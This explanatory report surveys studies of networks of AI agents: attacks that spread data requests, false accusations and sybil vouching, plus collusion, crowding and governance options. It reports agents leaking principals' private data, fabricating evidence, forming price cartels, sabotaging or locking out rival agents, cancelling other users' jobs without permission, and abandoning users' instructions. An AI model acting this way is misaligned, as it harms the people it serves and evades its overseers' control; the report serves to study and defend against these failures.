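The false claim about Heifer spread without anyone meaning to deceive, but an attacker can use the same channels deliberately. In April 2026, Microsoft Research described what happened when its researchers carried out such attacks on their internal platform of more than 100 agents.

The agents ran on OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5. They had been active for weeks, so they had memories, contacts and reputations that an attacker could exploit. The platform already had some safeguards, including limits on tool use and a 30-minute wait between posts.

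Several agents gave private data to an attacker, and a test of a single agent could have revealed that weakness. Microsoft Research therefore slightly overstates its case when it says that testing agents one at a time could not reproduce any of its results. But such a test couldn't have shown how far a message would travel, how many agents would join in an accusation, or whether the agents that confirmed a claim all belonged to one person.

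### A message that passes itself on

In the first attack, the researchers messaged one agent, asking for its principal's private data and telling it to pass the request on. The agent did both, and so did the next one. The message reached all six agents in the test group without further effort from the attacker, and each agent chose whom to contact next. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The wait between posts made no difference because the agents used direct messages.

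The victims' principals also had to pay for more than 100 calls to language models. Huang, Payne and colleagues later wrote in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (2026) that the message had passed through more than 100 agents, but the test group had only six.

Agents can keep each other busy even with harmless messages. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had email accounts and shared chat channels. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Someone asked two agents they didn't own to keep replying to each other, and the agents did so for at least nine days. The exchange cost little, at about 60,000 tokens, but neither agent ended it, and one set up a scheduled task to check for new messages indefinitely.

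### A false accusation

For the second attack, Microsoft's researchers got one agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, with 108 of the comments coming from the agent that posted it. Other agents made up evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been looking for ways to get more access. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

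The attacker used another agent's reputation and, because it never posted anything, did not risk its own. That agent's principal had neither written nor approved the accusation, but anyone who checked the agent's identity would have blamed the principal.

Many of the remedies for fake reviews wouldn't have helped either. Stakes and entry fees make it expensive for one attacker to pose as many customers, but this attacker didn't need to, because existing members of the platform joined in.

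Under Cairn's formula, an agent with ten perfect ratings scores 0.82. If 42 agents that have only read about it give it the worst possible rating, and each of those ratings counts half because the rater has never used the agent, the score drops to 0.35. The score would stay at 0.82 if the market accepted ratings only from agents that had dealt with the accused agent. On Microsoft's platform, a low score restricts access to tools, so a successful campaign could stop an innocent agent from doing its job.

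People can be targets too. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posed as an agent's owner and told it that a named person was dangerous. The agent emailed a warning to all its contacts, and several of them asked about it within minutes. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, but its account there was suspended for an unrelated reason. The case shows how quickly one agent can broadcast an accusation, but not that other agents would have believed it, because the recipients who responded were people.

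### Fake identities that vouch for one another

A careful agent might ask others to confirm a suspicious request. Microsoft's third attack exploited this habit. The attacker controlled three agents, which required only ordinary registration. All three made the same false claim to a victim and vouched for one another.

Many agents complied, but some refused, including one that replied "a chorus is not a credential". Of those that complied, one named five agents it had corresponded with and summarised each conversation. Another added text from the attacker to its standing instructions, which could have affected everything it did afterwards.

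Simple arithmetic supports that reply. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each witness is right 80 per cent of the time. If three independent witnesses confirm the claim, the odds that it is true are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. If all three are repeating what one such witness told them, the probability is only 80 per cent. If the person making the claim controls all three, their agreement is not evidence, because they would confirm the claim whether or not it was true.

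*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates this problem. In the simulation, methods that treat every report as independent quickly become less accurate as the number of reports grows, so an agent should count separate sources of evidence instead of reports. The simulation doesn't show how real agents behave, because its designers decided how the reports depended on one another.

Honest agents can also fail to check claims independently. A researcher working with Shapira and colleagues emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the story, but they confirmed their view by asking the chat account itself, and an impostor would have given the same answer as the owner. One agent described their agreement as "good redundancy", although both had relied on the same account.

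### Requests that hide who is asking

In Microsoft's fourth attack, the attacker sought private information about a principal without ever contacting that principal's agent. It gave another agent a harmless-sounding reason to ask for the information. This intermediary wrote its own request instead of forwarding the attacker's message. The new request was friendlier and more detailed, and it didn't mention the attacker.

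Over five messages, the target revealed its principal's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The intermediary passed these details to the attacker. A valid digital signature would not have protected the target, since the intermediary was the agent it appeared to be. Someone would have had to trace the messages between all three agents to see where the request came from.

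In other cases, agents forwarded false security alerts to their own principals. This let the attacker reach people it had never contacted.

An outsider can also control agents indirectly by editing a document they rely on. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow rules in an online file that the researcher could still edit. After some edits, the agent removed people from a chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent another agent the link to the file without being told to. If the second agent had adopted the rules, the researcher could have steered both by editing one file, much as Moltbook's operator could steer its members.

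### Agents that warned others

A few agents on Microsoft's platform became more cautious during the tests. One had only a general instruction to protect its principal's data, but began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

It is hard to say how much the manifesto helped. Microsoft Research reports that the new habits limited how far attacks spread, but gives no before-and-after success rates. It also had no similar group of agents without the manifesto for comparison.

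Shapira and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. A researcher asked the two Claude agents separately to move a file, and one complied while the other refused. Both agents used the same model, so testing one would not have predicted the other's response. When they later shared summaries of their work, the agent that had refused warned that the request looked like an attempt at manipulation, and the other agreed to refuse such requests from that researcher in future.

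In another case, an agent refused to broadcast a malicious message to other agents, even when the researcher disguised it or put the instructions in an image.

Simply believing more warnings isn't a solution, though, because agents could also end up believing more false accusations. In both the true warning about the researcher and the false accusation on Microsoft's platform, an agent told others that someone was behaving suspiciously.

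### Do newer models resist?

Microsoft's cases show that these failures can happen, but not how often they would. The relay reached only six agents, and for the fake identities, Microsoft reported only that "many" agents complied. Microsoft didn't break the results down by model, so it's unclear whether the GPT-5 agents did better than the GPT-4o ones, and all of these models are now old.

Huang and colleagues suggest that networks expose weaknesses even in strong models. They point out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to attacks in Microsoft's simulated market, whereas GPT-5 struggled on the platform. This comparison is weak because the models came from different companies and faced different attacks.

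Other experiments suggest that some newer models are harder to convert. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had one agent in a team of six programming agents try to convert the others to an idea. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, generally spread more easily. Few ideas spread far when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to persuade the rest. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

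A determined attacker may still succeed. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), harmful instructions spread through ordinary shared files in groups of 30 agents. They reached between 60 and 80 per cent of agents when the group used GPT-5.6 Luna, and at least 90 per cent when it used either of two other models. The attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took about 4,000 trial runs to develop, so better models may at least make attacks harder to develop. Attackers are already trying. Hundreds of posts on Moltbook in its first days contained prompt injections.

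False claims may be harder for agents to resist than instructions. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made up 540 claims and had one agent promote each of them to five others. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a simulated web. Agents that accepted a claim published articles supporting it on that web.

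When the researchers simply asked a model about the claims, it accepted at most 9 per cent of them. After ten rounds in the network, average acceptance was 35 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5, 40 per cent with Claude Opus 5, 50 per cent with GPT-5.5 and over 90 per cent with some Qwen models.

These figures exaggerate the effect of the network, because the models that answered alone had not read any of the liar's articles. A single agent that had read them might have believed many of the claims too. The claims were also about invented things, so nothing on the simulated web initially contradicted them directly. But that is true of many real scams. Yu and colleagues report that in 2026, paid services filled the web with articles about a smart wristband that didn't exist, and several AI assistants recommended it.

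In tests with two small models, removing the lying agent halfway through changed acceptance of its false claims by no more than one percentage point, probably because the articles and memories remained. A platform that bans an attacker therefore also has to deal with what the attacker left behind.

### Limits on forwarding

Microsoft Research recommends limits on how many steps a message can travel and how fast agents can send messages. How well these limits work depends on how many other agents each affected agent goes on to affect, on average. An outbreak tends to die out if that number is below 1 and can keep growing if it is above 1.

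*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) simulates how attacks spread among 32 agents. In one version, an affected agent sends a harmful message over each of its links 0.12 times on average, and a third of the recipients act on it. An agent with 16 links then affects 16 × 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.64 others on average, while one with 30 links affects 1.2. The chance of an outbreak reaching at least seven agents rises from 4.6 to 19.6 per cent. More contacts therefore help an attack spread, although they also make it easier to check a claim.

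Limiting the total number of messages each agent sends avoids this problem. If an affected agent sends an average of 1.8 harmful messages, regardless of how many links it has, it affects an average of only 0.6 others. But the same limit would also slow useful warnings.

A limit on how many steps a message can travel is less effective by itself. With a limit of three steps, a message reaches three agents if each recipient forwards it to one other, but 1,110 if every agent sends it to ten new ones. Agents can also get around the limit by accident. In Microsoft's fourth attack, the intermediary wrote a new message instead of forwarding the original, so a step counter attached to each message would have restarted at zero. To prevent this, the platform would have to count anything an agent writes in response to a message as another step.

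### Records of origin and independent checks

A record of which message led to which could have exposed the attacker behind the intermediary. It could also show that three witnesses got their information from the same source. But it would not show that one person had registered three separate accounts, so a platform would also need to verify who owns each account.

Such records are fairly easy to keep if one company runs the platform. If the agents belong to several companies, each company has to let somebody trace its messages, some of which will be confidential. In an open environment, nobody can make every participant keep records.

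An agent can partly protect itself by checking a request through a channel the sender didn't suggest. For example, if someone claims to be conducting an audit, the agent can ask its principal whether there is one. Asking takes the principal's time, so it makes most sense for requests that involve private data, money or changes to the agent's instructions.

### Warnings and corrections

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them. Yu and colleagues compared several defences and found that a general reminder to think independently was much less effective against false facts.

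| Defence | Share of agents that accepted the false claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Labels on official sources | 83% |
| Reminder to judge the evidence independently | 80% |
| Articles that refute the claim | 57% |
| Correction sent to every agent | 28% |

The difference probably arises because an agent can recognise an attempt to recruit it, while a false fact may look just like a true one. A specific correction identifies the claim to doubt. However, the platform first has to find out that the claim is false, and more than a quarter of the agents still believed it after the correction. The power to correct every agent at once would also be dangerous if someone used it to mislead them.

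### Finding an outbreak early

Operators can also look for unusual patterns across the whole network and quarantine agents that seem to be spreading an attack. Reid and colleagues describe mapping which agents influence which as a potential response, but researchers are still studying how to monitor whole populations of agents.

Operators may be able to watch some agents less closely than others. In the larger simulations reported in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a fifth of the affected agents caused 69 per cent of the further spread, so it would make sense to screen the most widely read files first.

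Software can also check memories before an agent saves them. In that study, an existing classifier caught every harmful memory from the main attack but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. The harmless examples resembled instructions, so false alarms should be rarer among ordinary notes.

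## When agents act alike, collude or fight

A network can also go wrong when nobody attacks it and every agent is trying to do what its principal asked, because the agents' choices can combine badly.

### The same mistake many times over

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, the software around the model and its context, so two agents that share all three will usually do much the same thing. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, 30 agents on one model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

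Identical titles are harmless, but agents can also make identical errors. Suppose ten companies each use an agent that has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a certain kind of forged invoice.

| | Ten independent agents | Ten identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that err | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one errs | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that more than half err | about 3 in a million | 5% |
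| Chance that all ten err | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

The identical agents are no less accurate on average, and there is a lower chance that at least one of them will make a mistake. But a forger who fools one fools all ten, and a company gains nothing by having one copy check another's work.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents were wrong on the same questions. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, N agents are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. For agents on the same model, ρ was about 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. At that correlation, even a million agents are equivalent to fewer than 1.5. When the agents ran on different models, ρ fell to 0.40 and ten were equivalent to 2.2.

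These were small, older models, and the questions concerned popular misconceptions, on which models may be unusually likely to agree. Still, mixing models probably helps only in part. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If each question had four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Jo (2026) cautions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models. Some questions are hard, and people would get the same ones wrong too.

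In a network of agents with different principals, nobody chooses the mix of models. Each company may sensibly pick the best model available, so most may end up with the same one. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared method can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because its failures coincide. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its tests, since they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models.

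### Crowding

Agents that act alike also get in one another's way. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Each agent had reason to send more requests as long as the others did, much as joining a network can be in each firm's interest and still leave all of them worse off.

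Better information doesn't necessarily prevent crowding. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of nine agents one last chance to submit a job. One server could take six jobs and another could take two. All saw the same correct notice that the larger server, which had been down, was working again. They would have completed eight jobs if seven had chosen the larger server and two the smaller. With four of the five models, all or nearly all the agents chose the larger server, so they completed about six jobs and left the smaller server idle or nearly idle. Agents on the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, mostly chose the smaller server and completed fewer than five.

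The agents struggled because they all had the same information and couldn't see one another's choices. Nine such agents do best by choosing at random. If each picks the larger server with a probability of 74 per cent, they complete 7.4 jobs on average.

Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a different random number without saying what it was for. This raised the average from 6.0 to 7.25 jobs with GPT-6.1 Sol and from about 5.0 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving all nine agents the same number did not produce this gain, so the gain came from the differences between agents. But Claude Haiku 5.5 agents still all chose the larger server. Crowding was harmless when there was enough capacity or time, for example when only six jobs were left.

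Crowds of buyers could cause similar trouble in a market. Reid and colleagues imagine many shopping agents that all switch to whichever insurer has just cut its price. The insurer responds to the rush by raising its price, and the agents all move to the next insurer.

### How sellers' agents keep prices high

Agents that are sellers can also profit from acting alike. Economists study this with the Bertrand pricing game, in which several sellers offer the same product. In the simplest version, buyers all go to the cheapest. If every seller pays $10 for the product and one charges $15, another can win all the customers by charging $14.90. The undercutting continues until the price is close to $10. The sellers would all earn more if they stayed at $15, but each is tempted to undercut the others.

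Anthropic ran the game with three to eight agents that had identical costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

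Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because competing sellers with the same costs may also charge the same price. A better test is whether the price is above the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with DeepSeek-R1 agents that could not communicate.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
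|---|---|
| Two, both told to plan ahead | 22% |
| Two, one told to think only of the present | 10% |
| Two, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three, all told to plan ahead | 36% |
| Four, all told to plan ahead | 11% |
| Five, all told to plan ahead | 3% |

Sellers can collude without communicating, but the collusion is fragile. It nearly vanished with five sellers, and it weakened when sellers had different aims or information. Differences in model size had almost no effect, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

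The sellers' instructions also affect prices, even if they never mention collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with two prompts. One emphasised long-run profit, while the other included the point that lower prices can bring in more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first.

Newer models don't reliably collude less. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has models run simulated vending businesses. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than its predecessors. But its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 internal simulation runs. Cartels can also break down by themselves. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes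 a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

### Why open prices can help sellers

Public prices help buyers find the cheapest seller, but they also help sellers notice when a rival undercuts them. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day when both charge a high price and $4 a day when both charge the competitive price. A shop that secretly undercuts the other earns $16 a day until its rival notices, after which both drop to $4. If the rival takes a month to notice, the shop gains an extra 30 × $6 = $180. If the rival's agent reads the public listing within a minute and matches the cut, the shop gains almost nothing, so it has no reason to undercut.

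Denmark provided a real example in 1993, when its competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions, expecting buyers to shop around and push prices down. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) report in *Government-assisted Oligopoly Coordination* that average prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while inflation was 1 to 2 per cent. They checked whether a business upturn or a capacity shortage could explain the rise, and concluded that publication had probably weakened competition between the firms.

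Software can do this monitoring with less effort than people can. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms, which did not use language models. In local markets with two or three sellers, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent after the stations adopted them. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the algorithms.

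The information an agent sees may matter as much as the model it runs on. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that read the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that read a summary of their own profits and revised their plans only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced one another. The two designs differed in several ways, so it isn't certain that hiding rivals' prices caused the change.

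Openness is therefore riskiest where there are few sellers and each can react quickly. In such a market, Maya's agent might do better to ask plumbers for private quotes than to rely on a public price list, because a plumber can then offer her a discount without the others finding out. But a seller could have its own agent pose as a customer to collect competitors' quotes.

### When agents have incompatible orders

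Collusion requires agents to recognise a common interest. Anthropic also tested what happens when they seem to have none. It asked three agents running on the same model to rewrite one program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. Some repeatedly shut down the others' programs or disguised their own as someone else's. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out of the server. In other runs, all but one agent gave up.

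Some agents worked out that the others were just following different orders, then apologised, cleaned up the damage, agreed on a truce and asked a person to decide. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all, while 98 per cent of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. That is a large improvement, but the figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some runs an agent locked the others out and then reversed this before they reached an agreement. A more capable agent can also do more damage before it stops.

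A truce between agents doesn't always give their users what they want, either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, considered which measures would favour it while looking neutral. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. If the three users had been rival companies, two might have objected.

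The agents could do so much harm partly because they had administrator rights on the server. Without those rights, they couldn't have locked one another out. The result therefore applies more to agents on shared systems with broad permissions than to, say, two shopping agents that can only exchange messages.

### When safety is nobody's job

Agents with the same goal can fail in less noticeable ways. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

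No system could both catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients and stay within budget. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, averaged over all 100. The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, at most half of those with sepsis. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation.

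Teams generally sacrificed more safety than single agents did. The table shows how many percentage points lower their safety scores were.

| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of these models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on another task.

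Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, single agents' average advantage over teams shrank from 24 points to 4. The same behaviours explained only 16 per cent of the gap in the news task.

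Many obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat, having agents review one another's work, and telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility. The most effective remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. This raised the sepsis score by an average of 32 points above that of an ordinary team. Naming a safety lead without writing down the requirements raised it by 26.

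All these agents worked for one principal, who could give the lead agent that authority. In a network, a supplier is unlikely to let a customer's agent rewrite its software, however good the customer's safety record is.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that did have different principals. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings in which users had to share something limited. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers facing a deadline shared the machines that test new code, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and friends shared a food order or a booking. In one version, a single agent served all the users. In another, each user had their own agent, and the agents could send messages.

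The table shows the group results in three of the settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Setting | Opus 5: one shared agent | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one shared agent | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one of the friends had a special request, such as eating early to fit a medication schedule. The shared agent honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did.

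The causes differed. In the computing setting, many agents never acted, and the share that did shrank as groups grew. With Sonnet 5, it fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. Agents on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had better group results, though the users whose jobs were cancelled would probably have objected.

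Timing was a large part of the problem with the food orders and bookings. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but the message was in its context at the time of ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of these runs honoured the request, compared with 46 per cent when rerun without the rule. Letting only one lead agent place the order made almost no difference, though a lead did help with the computing budget.

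In the clinic, clearer instructions were enough to raise the agents' success rate above the shared agent's. The agents had often offered urgent patients a later date or other advice instead of moving a routine appointment. When the researchers told them to book a same-day visit and to act on information from relatives, success with Opus 5 rose from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the shared agent.

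Separate agents therefore don't have to do worse than a shared agent, but they need procedures that a shared agent doesn't. However, everyone has to trust a shared agent with their private information, and it can't bargain for one user against another. The group results also don't show how each user fared. Someone whose job has a low priority might prefer a separate agent that argues for that job, even if the group does worse.

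### Which failures better models can fix

Better models will probably remove many of the failures that hurt every principal involved. All three owners of the fighting agents would want the fight to stop, so developers have a commercial reason to train models to end such fights. Mythos 5's truces suggest that this is feasible. But Anthropic concludes that coordination does not automatically emerge from greater intelligence or from good behaviour in individual agents, and the sepsis results support this.

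Collusion is harder to fix this way because it benefits the agent's owner. Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models, but it did worse at running its vending business. A shop that judged models only by profit might go back to an older one. Even if one developer trained its models never to collude, sellers could switch to another developer's. Customers need a rule that covers every seller in the market and someone to enforce it. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces watch for prices that rise together, although prices would also rise together if the sellers' costs went up.

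An overloaded queue needs a rule for a similar reason. An agent that asks once will lose its place to agents that ask 30 times a second. If each request cost a hundredth of a cent, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's test would have cost $240, while an agent that asked once would have paid almost nothing.

Even perfect reasoners may need outside help to avoid crowding. Nine identical agents with identical information cannot work out which two should go to the smaller server. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents random numbers and a rule assigning each number to a server, Sol and Haiku agents followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. GPT-6 Luna agents did not benefit as expected, so the rule's success also depends on whether agents follow it.

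## Choices that remain open to governments, companies and users

One choice is whether to make rules against failures such as collusion and crowding or to try to prevent some networks altogether. That depends partly on what people mean when they call agent networks inevitable.

### What each meaning would justify

Few of the arguments for expecting agent networks support the claim that they will arise whatever anyone does. If that claim were true, there would be no point in spending money to prevent them, and people should prepare instead. A bank could train its staff to deal with agents that pose as customers, for example, and a government could pay for more fraud investigators. Governments might also still be able to delay the networks and use the extra years to build ways of tracing agents to their owners.

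If the networks will arise unless many parties act together, it still makes sense to prepare for them, but joint action could also slow or limit them. This may not take very many parties, since a single large marketplace could be enough to push a network below its tipping point.

Whether to limit these networks depends on why firms join them and how much users gain. If firms join only to avoid losing customers to rivals, a joint limit could leave all of them better off. But if agents save people like Maya a third of the cost of finding a plumber, a limit would take that saving away.

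People can still shape AI agent networks that are called "inevitable" because they already exist, for example by changing their rules or limiting what agents can do there. They can also close them. Moltbook's existence doesn't show that a much larger network will follow, so it isn't a reason to stop trying to limit one.

### Is only the design still open?

Whether to allow networks of AI agents can be decided separately for each use. Agents that compare prices on public websites may be nearly impossible to stop, since anyone can send one out without asking permission. But hospitals don't have to let agents bargain over intensive-care beds, and banks don't have to let agents lend to one another overnight. Governments already license hospitals and banks, so they could forbid both practices. Tomašev and colleagues claim that the challenge is how to design an agent economy, not whether to create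 one, but that would follow only if just one network were possible and its arrival date were fixed.

The timing of an outcome can also remain open to choice even when the outcome itself is certain. Suppose it were certain that households' agents will trade electricity with one another by 2040. A regulator could still bar them from the grid until 2032 and use the time to test how they behave in a shortage.

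Tomašev and colleagues allow for such refusals. They accept that some areas may always need human decisions, and that riskier sectors may require agents to pass tests in a sealed environment first. They also want major changes to require the support of everyone affected, who could presumably withhold it. Their suggested pilots include managing a university campus's energy, a city's delivery vehicles and a farming district's water. If a pilot went badly, it might be sensible to leave that job to people.

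The argument that large agent networks are inevitable is more convincing as a warning against doing nothing. If nobody sets terms for an agent economy, firms and users will create one through thousands of separate decisions, and its rules may suit hardly anyone. That is a good reason to start designing the rules early, but people who do so can still refuse particular networks.

### Planned or unplanned, sealed or joined

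Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where agents trade with one another. Someone may plan such an economy, or it may arise as a side effect of many people adopting agents. It may also be sealed off from the human economy or connected to it.

| | Sealed off | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A test market with play money | A pilot in which agents buy a campus's electricity |
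| Unplanned | Agents trade favours for points that nobody can cash in | Agents shop and sell on ordinary websites with ordinary money |

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, by default, AI agents will form an economy that is unplanned and connected to the human one. In practice, the agents would simply take part in the existing economy. A completely sealed market would be useless, because its agents couldn't buy anything their owners want. The practical question is what to let pass between the agents' market and the wider economy, and how fast.

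One proposal is a separate currency for agents, which people could exchange for ordinary money under supervision. Such a currency could make access to shared resources fairer. For example, a town might give every resident 100 credits a month, which their agents would use to bid for shared computing time. The aim, borrowed from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is an outcome in which nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

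This would work only if there were limits on buying credits with ordinary money, since rich residents could otherwise outbid everyone else. Even with equal budgets, some agents might still bid better than others, and residents without an agent would need another way to take part.

### How a partial barrier could limit a crash

The main purpose of a barrier is to stop trouble among agents from spreading. In the flash crash of 2010, US shares temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion, and Reid and colleagues note that automated trading was implicated as a contributor. Tomašev and colleagues fear that a similar crash among agents could spill over into the human economy.

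An invented case shows why a barrier might help. Ten thousand small businesses have agents that buy online services from one another, and each agent can draw on a bank account holding $10,000. A false report claims that several large suppliers are about to close, so the agents rush to book the remaining ones. Prices rise, which the agents take as further evidence of a shortage. If people take an hour to step in, the agents could have spent all $100 million by then.

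Now suppose the agents can pay only in credits. Each agent holds $500 worth and can buy at most another $200 worth per hour, so it can spend no more than $700 in the first hour. This limits the total for all the agents in that hour to $7 million. Supervisors can also stop the sale of credits while they check the report.

The barrier has costs even when nothing goes wrong. If Maya's agent finds a good offer for a $2,000 website, it has to wait seven and a half hours to collect enough credits, and someone else may take the offer first. The businesses also have $5 million tied up in credits, which could earn them $250,000 a year at 5 per cent interest. If missed deals cost each business another $200 a year, the total cost is $2.25 million a year.

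The barrier keeps up to $93 million out of the crash. If all of that would otherwise be lost, the barrier is worth its cost as long as such crashes would happen more often than once every 41 years. But when a buyer overpays, the seller receives the money. If only a tenth of the $93 million is a real loss, for example because some buyers go bankrupt, the barrier is worth its cost only if such crashes would happen more often than about once every four years.

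A barrier between credits and dollars can start a panic, because agents that expect supervisors to close the exchange have a reason to convert their credits to dollars before others do. The barrier also fails if sellers accept dollars directly, and a seller that does so would win customers who don't want to wait. The rule would therefore have to bind most sellers, which raises the same collective action problem that makes agent networks hard to limit.

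### Who can act at each level of governance

How much one company can do about these problems depends on the rules it shares with the companies whose agents it meets. Reid and colleagues list many possible controls for each level of governance, along with unsolved problems. The table gives a selection.

| Level | Who can act | Two controls | An unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The organisation that runs the agents | Fixed forms for requests between agents; a shutdown that also stops any helper agents | How to approve an agent when nobody can list everything it might do |
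| Federated | Each member, and whoever sets the shared rules | A cooling-off period before deals become final; joint tests of members' agents | How to build realistic long-term tests for agents with opposing goals |
| Open environment | Each organisation for its own agents; groups of organisations for shared infrastructure | Tight limits on what an agent can do; digital signatures on shared tools | How to halt a failure that spreads across several platforms |

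Some of these controls are ordinary. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form, the empty field for the departure airport would have made the booking agent stop and ask.

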